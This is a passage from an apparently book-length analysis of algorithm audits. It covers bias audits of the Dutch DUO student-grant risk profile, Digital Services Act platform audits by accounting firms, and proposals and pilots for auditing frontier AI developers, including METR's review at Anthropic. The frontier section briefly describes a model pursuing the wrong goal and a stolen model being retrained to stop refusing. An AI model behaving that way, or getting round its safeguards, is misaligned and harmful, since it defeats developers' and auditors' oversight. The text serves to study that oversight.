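The total ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. Its staff then worked down the list in each area and chose students to visit. Their instructions were, for example, to skip student houses and to look for people registered with relatives. Contractors made the visits, and DUO could then reclaim money and impose a fine. The Dutch education ministry, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2024), counted about 26,800 visited students, and DUO found misuse by roughly a third of them.

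The profile had fixed weights and did not learn from data, so DUO did not consider it AI. But it affected how people were treated, as did the simple statistical test that AstraZeneca put under its AI rules. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias") traces the criteria to workshops in 2010, where officials relied on experience and common sense. The weights came from a data study with a comparison group that nobody had documented. If investigators had mostly checked certain kinds of student before 2010, those students would have made up most of the known cases, received higher weights and then been checked even more.

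### How suspicion arose

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students whom DUO accused of misuse, and that 367 of these students had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers may differ from the others DUO accused, so this did not prove that DUO's checks were biased. The report was alarming enough that the minister suspended the profile and switched to random checks.

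According to Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023), lawyers in two court cases in 2021 and 2022 had already warned DUO of possible ethnic profiling. One accused student had noticed that DUO sent the same email to 29 others, most of them from ethnic minorities.

### The first report by Algorithm Audit

DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, so this was a second-party audit. The auditors held workshops with staff and read about 125 documents from DUO, but could not check whether they had received everything. DUO also gave them data that included records from the wrong years, and they had to correct an earlier version of the report.

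DUO did not record students' migration background, so the auditors first examined whether the three criteria predicted misuse. They used DUO's random checks of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, which had found misuse by 3.6% of students in the first group and 3.8% in the second. Some categories of distance were statistically linked to misuse, but the auditors found no consistent link for age or type of education.

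The two samples behind that result contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, too few to rule out a real link. Algorithm Audit recommended a larger random sample before DUO used any such profile again.

### What the group data revealed

In May 2024 the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, supplied the missing information by linking DUO's records on more than 300,000 students to data on where the students and their parents were born. To protect privacy, it gave the auditors only totals for groups, such as vocational students aged 19 or 20 who lived one to two kilometres from their parents. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld those for the smallest groups.

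The auditors could then follow the make-up of the student population through each stage of the process. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) counts students as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

| Group in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All 248,650 recipients of the grant | 22.0% |
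| Students whom the profile rated high risk | 36.0% |
| The 2,810 students whom staff selected for a visit | 63.2% |
| The 1,570 visited students with no misuse found | 45.5% |
| The 1,240 visited students with misuse found | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, students in this group were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk rating and 6.2 times as likely to be selected. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

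Type of education and distance from parents acted as proxies, neutral-looking facts that correlate with a protected trait. In 2014, 63% of students in the lowest levels of vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13% of university students. The share was also much higher among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents than among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these two effects, because students with a non-European background tended to be older.

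The staff's selections added more to the disparity than the profile did. Among students the profile rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Establishing the cause was outside the auditors' remit, but they found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that instructions such as skipping student houses may have contributed to the disparity.

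By 2019 most recipients were vocational students, and the profile rated students with a non-European background high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin (0.9 times the rate). This was partly because DUO often did not know where migrants' parents lived and put these students in an "unknown" category. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin. An auditor who tested only the algorithm's high-risk ratings that year could have missed the problem.

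The last rows of the table imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and about 16% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases among students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. More visits would explain more cases, but not why a larger share of the visits found misuse. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected, or the visits themselves may have been biased. The auditors could not tell which, because they had no data on how the visits went and the random samples were too small.

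### Looking for disadvantaged groups without data on origin

Few auditors can ask a national statistics office for help, and European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used the DUO case to test a tool for auditors who lack such data. The user chooses an outcome to compare, in this case a high-risk rating, and the tool then searches for groups with unusual rates:

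1. It sets aside 20% of the students for later testing and puts the rest in a single cluster.
2. It picks the cluster in which the outcome varies most and splits it in two, keeping students with similar education, age and distance together.
3. It repeats this until another split would make a cluster smaller than a set minimum.
4. It assigns the remaining 20% to the nearest clusters and tests whether each cluster's rate differs from everyone else's by more than chance would explain. Because it runs several tests, it sets a stricter threshold for each.

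The tool found three clusters among the 214,599 students whose risk category was known in 2014.

| Students in cluster | Typical members | Rated high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | Students at universities of applied sciences | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | Vocational students, often living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

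The tool did not have the figures in the last column. The researchers estimated them afterwards from the group totals by taking a weighted average. If a cluster contained 60 students from a group in which 50% had a non-European background and 40 from a group in which 10% did, the estimate would be (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1) / 100, or 34%.

The second and third clusters' ratings matched the students' backgrounds, which is encouraging, but the test was easy because the tool sorted students by the same three facts that the profile used to score them. It was therefore bound to find groups with different scores. Without the figures from Statistics Netherlands, an auditor would have learned that the profile targeted vocational students who lived near their parents, but would still have had to suspect a connection with migration. Holstege and colleagues also applied the tool only to the profile's ratings,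 not to the staff's selections, where the disparity was larger. They recommend it as a starting point for human experts and acknowledge that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination.

### PwC's separate investigation

The ministry commissioned its own investigation from PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms. PwC looked at how officials had designed and validated the checks, whether the checks could discriminate, how DUO handled data, and what harm students might have suffered. It also looked at who had missed earlier warnings and how to improve complaints and appeals. Its team held 52 interviews and studied about 3,500 documents.

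PwC finished before the data on migration background arrived, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. Algorithm Audit had considered a similar method and rejected it as unsound. PwC then applied the American four-fifths rule, because it knew of no European equivalent. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) calls bias "likely" and reports that the staff's selections failed this test, while the profile failed it only in some years.

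The documents showed that by February 2010 the officials developing the profile knew it mostly picked out vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. Algorithm Audit had found no sign of this awareness in the much smaller set of documents it received from DUO. Even a thorough auditor can miss something this important when it depends on the auditee for documents.

Although PwC is an accounting firm, its report was not a financial-style audit. PwC states that accountants did not prepare the report, that it accepted the information it received as correct without verifying it, and that it did not judge whether the checks were lawful.

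### Who decided whether the profile was justified

Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing misuse of grants is a legitimate aim, but whether the algorithm was an acceptable way to pursue it is partly a question of values.

In 2014, about 96% of students checked at random had done nothing wrong, compared with about 61% of those checked through the risk-based process. Targeting caught more misuse per visit and bothered fewer innocent students, but it concentrated the needless visits on one part of the population. Statisticians can estimate both effects, but their estimates don't settle how much extra intrusion one group should bear.

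Algorithm Audit declined to give a normative or legal verdict, so others had to make that judgement. On 1 March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, concluded from PwC's work that indirect discrimination had occurred, and apologised. According to Computable, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, an independent regulator, later found that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO's use of the algorithm was therefore discriminatory and unlawful.

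In written answers to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government agreed that type of education was not a justified criterion, but noted that the equal-treatment act does not cover it. In *Profiled without protection* (2024), Amnesty International objected to the higher risk of being flagged for vocational students as well as for racialised groups. An auditor who checked only for the traits listed in the act would have had no reason to ask whether it was fair to target vocational students.

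The government and its advisers have not agreed on what should replace the profile. Dijkgraaf kept the random checks for now but wanted a new, properly tested form of risk-based selection, because random visits find little misuse. In June 2026 a state commission recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

### Repayment and compensation

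In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012. DUO began refunding the money in September 2025. In April 2026 the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026) accepted that the state was also liable for damages. It plans to offer €500 each to about 12,000 people who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 each plus interest to about 10,000 who had to pay a fine or return money. People in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead.

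The ministry expects to spend €80 million on the compensation scheme, about half of it on administration, and to finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to people who did misuse the grant, because DUO gathered the evidence against them unlawfully. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some former students doubt that it can be objective.

These consequences are much larger than those of any audit under New York City's hiring law. But the audits of DUO began only after journalists had embarrassed the government, more than a decade after the checks started. The criteria had been public since 2012, when the government described them in a letter to parliament. The process had also gone through privacy audits and yearly reviews of its effectiveness, but none of these had looked for indirect discrimination.

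### Public audit offices

DUO and the ministry chose their own auditors and set the questions. By contrast, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the central government's spending and performance, selects its own subjects and has a legal right to the information it needs from ministries. It reports to parliament and the public.

In 2022 the court examined nine government algorithms against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. The other six had failings ranging from weak control over performance to risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. DUO's profile was still in use but was not among the nine, which shows that even an auditor with strong powers can miss a bad system if it examines only a sample.

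New York's State Comptroller has constitutional and statutory authority to audit state agencies and local governments. Besides auditing the enforcement of New York City's hiring law, the office has reviewed how public agencies govern their own use of AI. A 2023 audit found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" at a sample of city agencies, including the police and the child-welfare agency. A 2025 report concluded that the state government also lacked an effective AI governance framework for its agencies.

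The Comptroller's staff later checked the city's progress. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing risks, but it still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools, consistent citywide standards and a formal process for complaints from the public.

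| Auditor | Who chose the subject | Access to evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University, for pymetrics | Company and auditors, by contract | What the contract allowed | Full report, after the company's review |
| AstraZeneca's outside firm | The company | Interviews and sample documents | No report |
| Algorithm Audit, for DUO | DUO | DUO's documents and data, later group totals from Statistics Netherlands | Reports sent to parliament |
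| Netherlands Court of Audit | The court | Legal right to government information | Public report to parliament |
| New York State Comptroller | The Comptroller | Legal authority to examine public bodies | Public report and follow-up |

A public audit office can therefore publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next contract. But it generally cannot force an agency to act on the finding, as the city's slow progress shows. Its authority also may not extend to the code of a private company that supplies the agency's software.

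The New York reviews were governance audits, so they could not establish whether a particular tool treated people unfairly. They did find a weakness in the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use. This would matter in a case like DUO's, because an agency could easily leave out a simple scoring formula that its staff did not think of as AI.

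## Accounting firms and the European Union's platform audits

The European Union relies on private auditors to check the largest online platforms, and it requires the platforms to hire and pay them. This duty comes from Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. It applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

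Most of these services use AI to decide what people see. Recommender systems choose the next video on YouTube and the order of posts on Facebook. Under the act, each platform must assess every year how its design and algorithms could contribute to "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse and minors. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. The auditor checks whether the platform did this and whether it met dozens of narrower duties, such as telling users why it removed their posts.

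### The rules for auditors

The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, set out the audit procedure in a delegated regulation in October 2023. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes the three conclusions an auditor can reach on each duty:

- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor recommends minor improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks it used.
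- Negative: the platform did not comply.

The same three labels apply to the overall opinion, and a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Auditors who cannot get enough evidence may decline to reach a conclusion, but they must explain why. Any conclusion they do reach requires "reasonable assurance", the same high but not absolute level that a financial auditor needs.

An auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years, a limit the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not set. It must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and algorithms. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify taking other measures.

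These rules require much more than the AI Act, which lets the providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, but the audits they require are still second-party.

### Who audits the platforms

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. A year later, Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, found that only AliExpress and X had changed auditors.

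| Auditor | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat | The same ten |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando | The same four |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | Amazon, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | X | AliExpress, Pornhub |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
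| BDO | None | X |

The second column lists only the original 19 services and Pornhub, one of four services that published a first audit in 2025. The AliExpress entry is based on a December 2025 report that Zornetta cites.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Few other organisations had the expertise in both risk management and technology that the act required. Many of the accounting firms already did business with the platforms.

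The third round was still incomplete at the start of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

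### What the auditors concluded

Zornetta counted the verdicts in the first 19 reports. The table shows five of the services.

| Service | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YouTube | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
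| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

"Partly compliant" probably means a failure, though it is not one of the three official conclusions. Across all 19 reports, 11% of the verdicts that auditors reached were partly compliant or non-compliant. KPMG (2026) counted the same share of negative conclusions for that year.

In the second round, the share of negative conclusions fell to 6%. Yet 19 of the 23 services that published reports got a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive one. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. Wikipedia, which had a perfect record in the first round, must therefore have failed at least one duty in the second. Because auditors check dozens of duties, even a low failure rate gives almost every service a negative overall opinion, which makes that opinion a poor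 measure of how well a platform behaves.

The auditors did find specific faults. EY reported that Facebook's transparency reports left out restrictions on users' ability to earn money from their posts. Deloitte found that Booking.com had failed 17 duties but could not reach a conclusion on another 30. In the second round, services most often failed the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to appeal. Auditors gave 43% of the services a negative conclusion on this duty. These duties are fairly concrete, so an auditor can compare what the platform sent or published with what the act requires.

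### How EY checked YouTube's risk duties

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are much harder to audit. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examined how EY handled them in its 2024 report on YouTube.

EY first needed a criterion. The delegated regulation requires auditors to consider whether a platform assessed its risks diligently and whether its measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. An auditor could make this testable, for example by setting a maximum share of harmful videos among those YouTube recommends to a new account for a 14-year-old. Holznagel found that auditors barely attempted this. In the Facebook audit, for example, EY copied the text of the act as its criterion and added Meta's own definitions of vague words where Meta had them. The passages Holznagel quotes from the YouTube report are no more specific.

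EY drew its evidence from YouTube's risk assessment and the documentation and code of its recommender system. It inspected the scales YouTube had used to score each risk's likelihood and severity, and the reasons for the scores. It also checked that the main factors in the recommender's code matched those YouTube describes publicly. EY concluded from the reasoning in the risk assessment that YouTube had properly considered how people might manipulate the service.

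EY's conclusions on these duties were favourable. Albert reports that only X got a negative conclusion on them in the first round, and YouTube was not among the four services on which auditors withheld their opinion.

Suppose YouTube had rated it unlikely that its recommendations would lead teenagers to videos promoting extreme diets. EY's checks could show that YouTube had used a rating scale and written down a reason, but not whether the recommendations were in fact leading teenagers to such videos. The audit fits Michael Power's description of auditors who examine an organisation's controls instead of its conduct.

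EY used the code to check a public description, but it declined to give an opinion or any other assurance on how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained its refusal by saying that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel answers that these are reasons to test an algorithm, which seems right. The regulation makes such tests compulsory only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts", but Holznagel argues that years of research, journalism and leaks about recommender systems should have raised some.

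EY came closest to testing the algorithm's behaviour when it audited a different duty, the duty to give users some control over their recommendations. It changed the settings on YouTube and compared the recommendations before and after. This was a real test, but Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Checkbox* that EY did not report how much difference the settings made.

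### Different tests for the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule they examined forbids platforms from showing profiling-based ads to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.

EY wrote that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but it gave no method or error rate. In its audits of Facebook and Instagram, it accepted a user's stated age as reasonable certainty. Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors. This strongly protects a 14-year-old who gives her real age but not one who claims to be 20, and the audit would still be positive. KPMG withheld its opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, so its audit did not examine the platform's ability to recognise them.

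The auditors also differed in how openly they admitted the limits of their work. KPMG wrote that it could not establish whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube got positive conclusions on claims that had no published support. They studied only four reports and could not see the confidential versions, so EY may have had better evidence than it published. But a reader who compared the public conclusions could easily think a platform had performed worse when its auditor had only been more candid.

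The researchers propose that auditors simulate users, as academics have done with sock-puppet accounts. An auditor could create accounts that all claim to be adults, have half of them behave like typical 14-year-olds, and compare the ads the two groups see. Small choices about the accounts can change the result, and platforms alter their systems constantly, but such tests would avoid relying on the platform's description of itself, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok used the words "You commented on similar videos" to explain 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts that had never commented on anything.

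### Who decides what is "reasonable"

Critics' most basic complaint is that nobody has defined what counts as a reasonable measure against a systemic risk. Zornetta notes that the Commission deliberately left benchmarks and methods open so that good practice could develop. The regulation also requires platforms to tell the auditor which benchmarks they use, and in practice the platform often supplies the standard it is audited against.

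EY's contract with Meta, which the regulation requires them to publish with the audit, states that EY will not give opinions on legal interpretation. Under the report, Meta is responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that its definition was inadequate. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but the audit usefully made it public.

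The act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Campaign groups had complained that when Facebook users switched to this feed, the setting did not last. EY did not mention the problem, probably because it had never asked whether a user's choice had to last to count as a choice.

The German Marshall Fund paper on audit washing distinguishes audits from assessments, which only compare a company with its own goals. It cites a privacy assessment Google once submitted, which suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against the company. Parts of the platform audits are closer to assessments under this definition.

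The large audit firms can fairly reply that they warned the Commission, before it adopted the regulation, that letting auditors define the criteria would make reports hard to compare and could threaten auditors' independence. An accounting firm also has no special authority to decide how much risk to democracy is acceptable. However, the firms then accepted the work and gave reasonable assurance that platforms had complied with the act. If the platform has defined the key terms, an auditor can honestly say only that it complied with its own reading of the act. Holznagel wants auditors to publish their own interpretations, even if these conflict, because regulators and courts could learn from the disagreement.

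Similar problems affect duties that sound simple. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight reports on the duty to let influencers label their advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty inconsistently, yet found every platform compliant.

### Duties left without an opinion

EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including its main duties on systemic risk and minors, because the Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with them. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. It argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

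This argument is weak. Someone else may always have evidence that an auditor lacks, which is one reason the required assurance is high but not absolute. Holznagel finds no exception in Article 37 for duties under investigation, and EY itself reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The practice also helps the platforms most likely to have broken the law, because they receive no conclusion where they might have received a negative one.

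FTI did not follow the group's advice when it audited X. The Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023, but FTI still gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X also said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never provided the assessment.

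FTI also criticised X's treatment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks. Here FTI was reviewing X's analysis and did not measure how far the posts spread. But the criticism shows that an auditor can find fault with a risk assessment without an official benchmark.

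X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Some of the apparent improvement between the two rounds may therefore come from withheld conclusions replacing negative ones.

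Plants in Gujarat could look for lenient pollution auditors, and nothing in the act prevents platforms from doing the same. X has not said that it replaced FTI for being too critical, and companies change auditors for other reasons. AliExpress apparently moved in the opposite direction, from KPMG to FTI. Still, auditors now know that a platform can dismiss a critical firm after one year. Hartmann and colleagues warn that large companies can use their market power over paid auditors. They want campaign groups and investigative journalists to have access to platforms' data so they can do their own audits.

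### What the Commission did

The Commission receives the audit reports but bases its decisions on its own investigations. Although FTI criticized X, it found that the company gave outside researchers proper access to public data. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, including the duty to provide this access. X is challenging the fine, and the US government has announced that it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

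In other cases the Commission examined matters on which auditors had given no opinion. KPMG had given none on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, and in July 2026 the Commission found that TikTok had failed to shield children's accounts from adults (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026). KPMG had also withheld its opinion on AliExpress's systemic risks, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

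The Commission has shown that the standard "reasonable, proportionate and effective" can be applied to a real platform. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, it announced its preliminary finding that the shopping site Temu's measures against illegal products did not meet that standard. Temu had published no audit by December 2025, so there was no auditor's opinion to compare with this finding.

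By the end of 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may leave duties that are under investigation out of their audits. It has since begun evaluating the whole act and asked for evidence. In July 2025 it filled one gap in the criteria by publishing guidelines on protecting minors, and Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms now compare their practices with the guidelines. Auditors can make the same comparison, but a platform can formally comply and still expose children to harm.

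OpenAI will soon have to commission a yearly audit of ChatGPT under the act. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Google has already added suicide, self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots to the risks it assesses. ChatGPT's auditor will have to either decide what counts as a reasonable measure against these risks or leave that decision to OpenAI.

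## Outside auditors for leading AI developers

ChatGPT's audit under the Digital Services Act will cover a service that people already use. But OpenAI and its competitors also train and internally use models they have not released, and they have to protect those models from theft. Outsiders could audit face-analysis software by sending it photos, but they can't test a company's security that way. In 2026 researchers, and then the US government, proposed audits of safety and security across a whole company.

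### What a frontier audit would examine

Miles Brundage, of the non-profit AVERI, and more than 40 co-authors described such audits in January 2026 in *Frontier AI Auditing*. "Frontier" AI here means general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. Outside auditors with access to confidential information would check what a developer claims about safety and security. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

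- Someone misuses a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack.
- A model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, for example by pursuing the wrong goal and damaging a user's property.
- Thieves steal a model or users' data.
- Wide use of AI has harmful social effects, such as addiction to chatbots or conversations that make self-harm more likely.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's software, computing hardware and governance together, including how its staff use models before release. This is meant to prevent what they call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an evaluator might send a model thousands of requests for help making a nerve agent, find that it refuses them all, and accept the developer's claim that it will not help anyone make one. But if the developer keeps the model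 on a poorly protected server, a thief could copy it and train it to stop refusing.

### Access and levels of assurance

Auditors would need to examine the models' internal workings, learn how the developer trains them and divides its computing power among projects, read governance records and interview staff. Developers have good reasons to guard some of this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that no outsider may see, although somebody would have to check the summary for accuracy.

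Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception, so for now a developer determined to mislead its auditors might succeed.

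A yearly audit would also go out of date quickly, because a developer may release several models in a year. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when an important assumption no longer held. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out further reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the systems between reviews.

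### Who would check the auditors

To protect independence, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, whereas Meta defined ambiguous terms for EY in its platform audits. Developers would be allowed to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions.

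A new non-profit body would oversee the auditors, much like the board that Congress created after Enron's collapse. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The audited company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

The proposal is less definite about how to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund, but it had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers and few people qualified to audit them.

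Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could benefit from more audits, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the insurance start-up AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions. Their experience is useful, but their employers' interests may also influence their view that audits are needed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, had already begun something similar on a smaller scale. In 2026 it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI helps a company build better AI, which then speeds up the research further, the company may have dangerous models before it has finished their safeguards.

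Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees interviewed some 15 people at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also studied test results for released and unreleased models, and data on computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

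METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
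|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic progressed as much in one year as it would have in nearly two at the old speed. The lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the index undervalues Anthropic's models.

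METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, this means that if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The summary is fair but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Much of an AI researcher's work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, has no known correct answer to check against.

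### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publications, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

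This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have. A document on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, which would add to the risk METR was studying. But readers who doubt the estimate can examine only the less informative part of the evidence. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them, so another expert who saw the same files might have estimated 1.5.

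Investors do not see a financial auditor's working papers either, but inspectors from the US oversight board can read them, and a court can order the firm to hand them over. METR's readers have no such inspector to rely on. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a confidential version can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The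 public wording was literally true of that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's work on the August report is closer to an audit than its estimate of the speed-up, because Anthropic had set a criterion for itself, an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A reader with only the public version of the report would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic on this point.

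METR does not fit neatly into the usual classes of auditor. It took no payment from Anthropic, so it had no fee to lose, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. But it worked by agreement with the company, on terms that allowed redactions. It also depends on developers for continued access. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and any of them could decline the next one.

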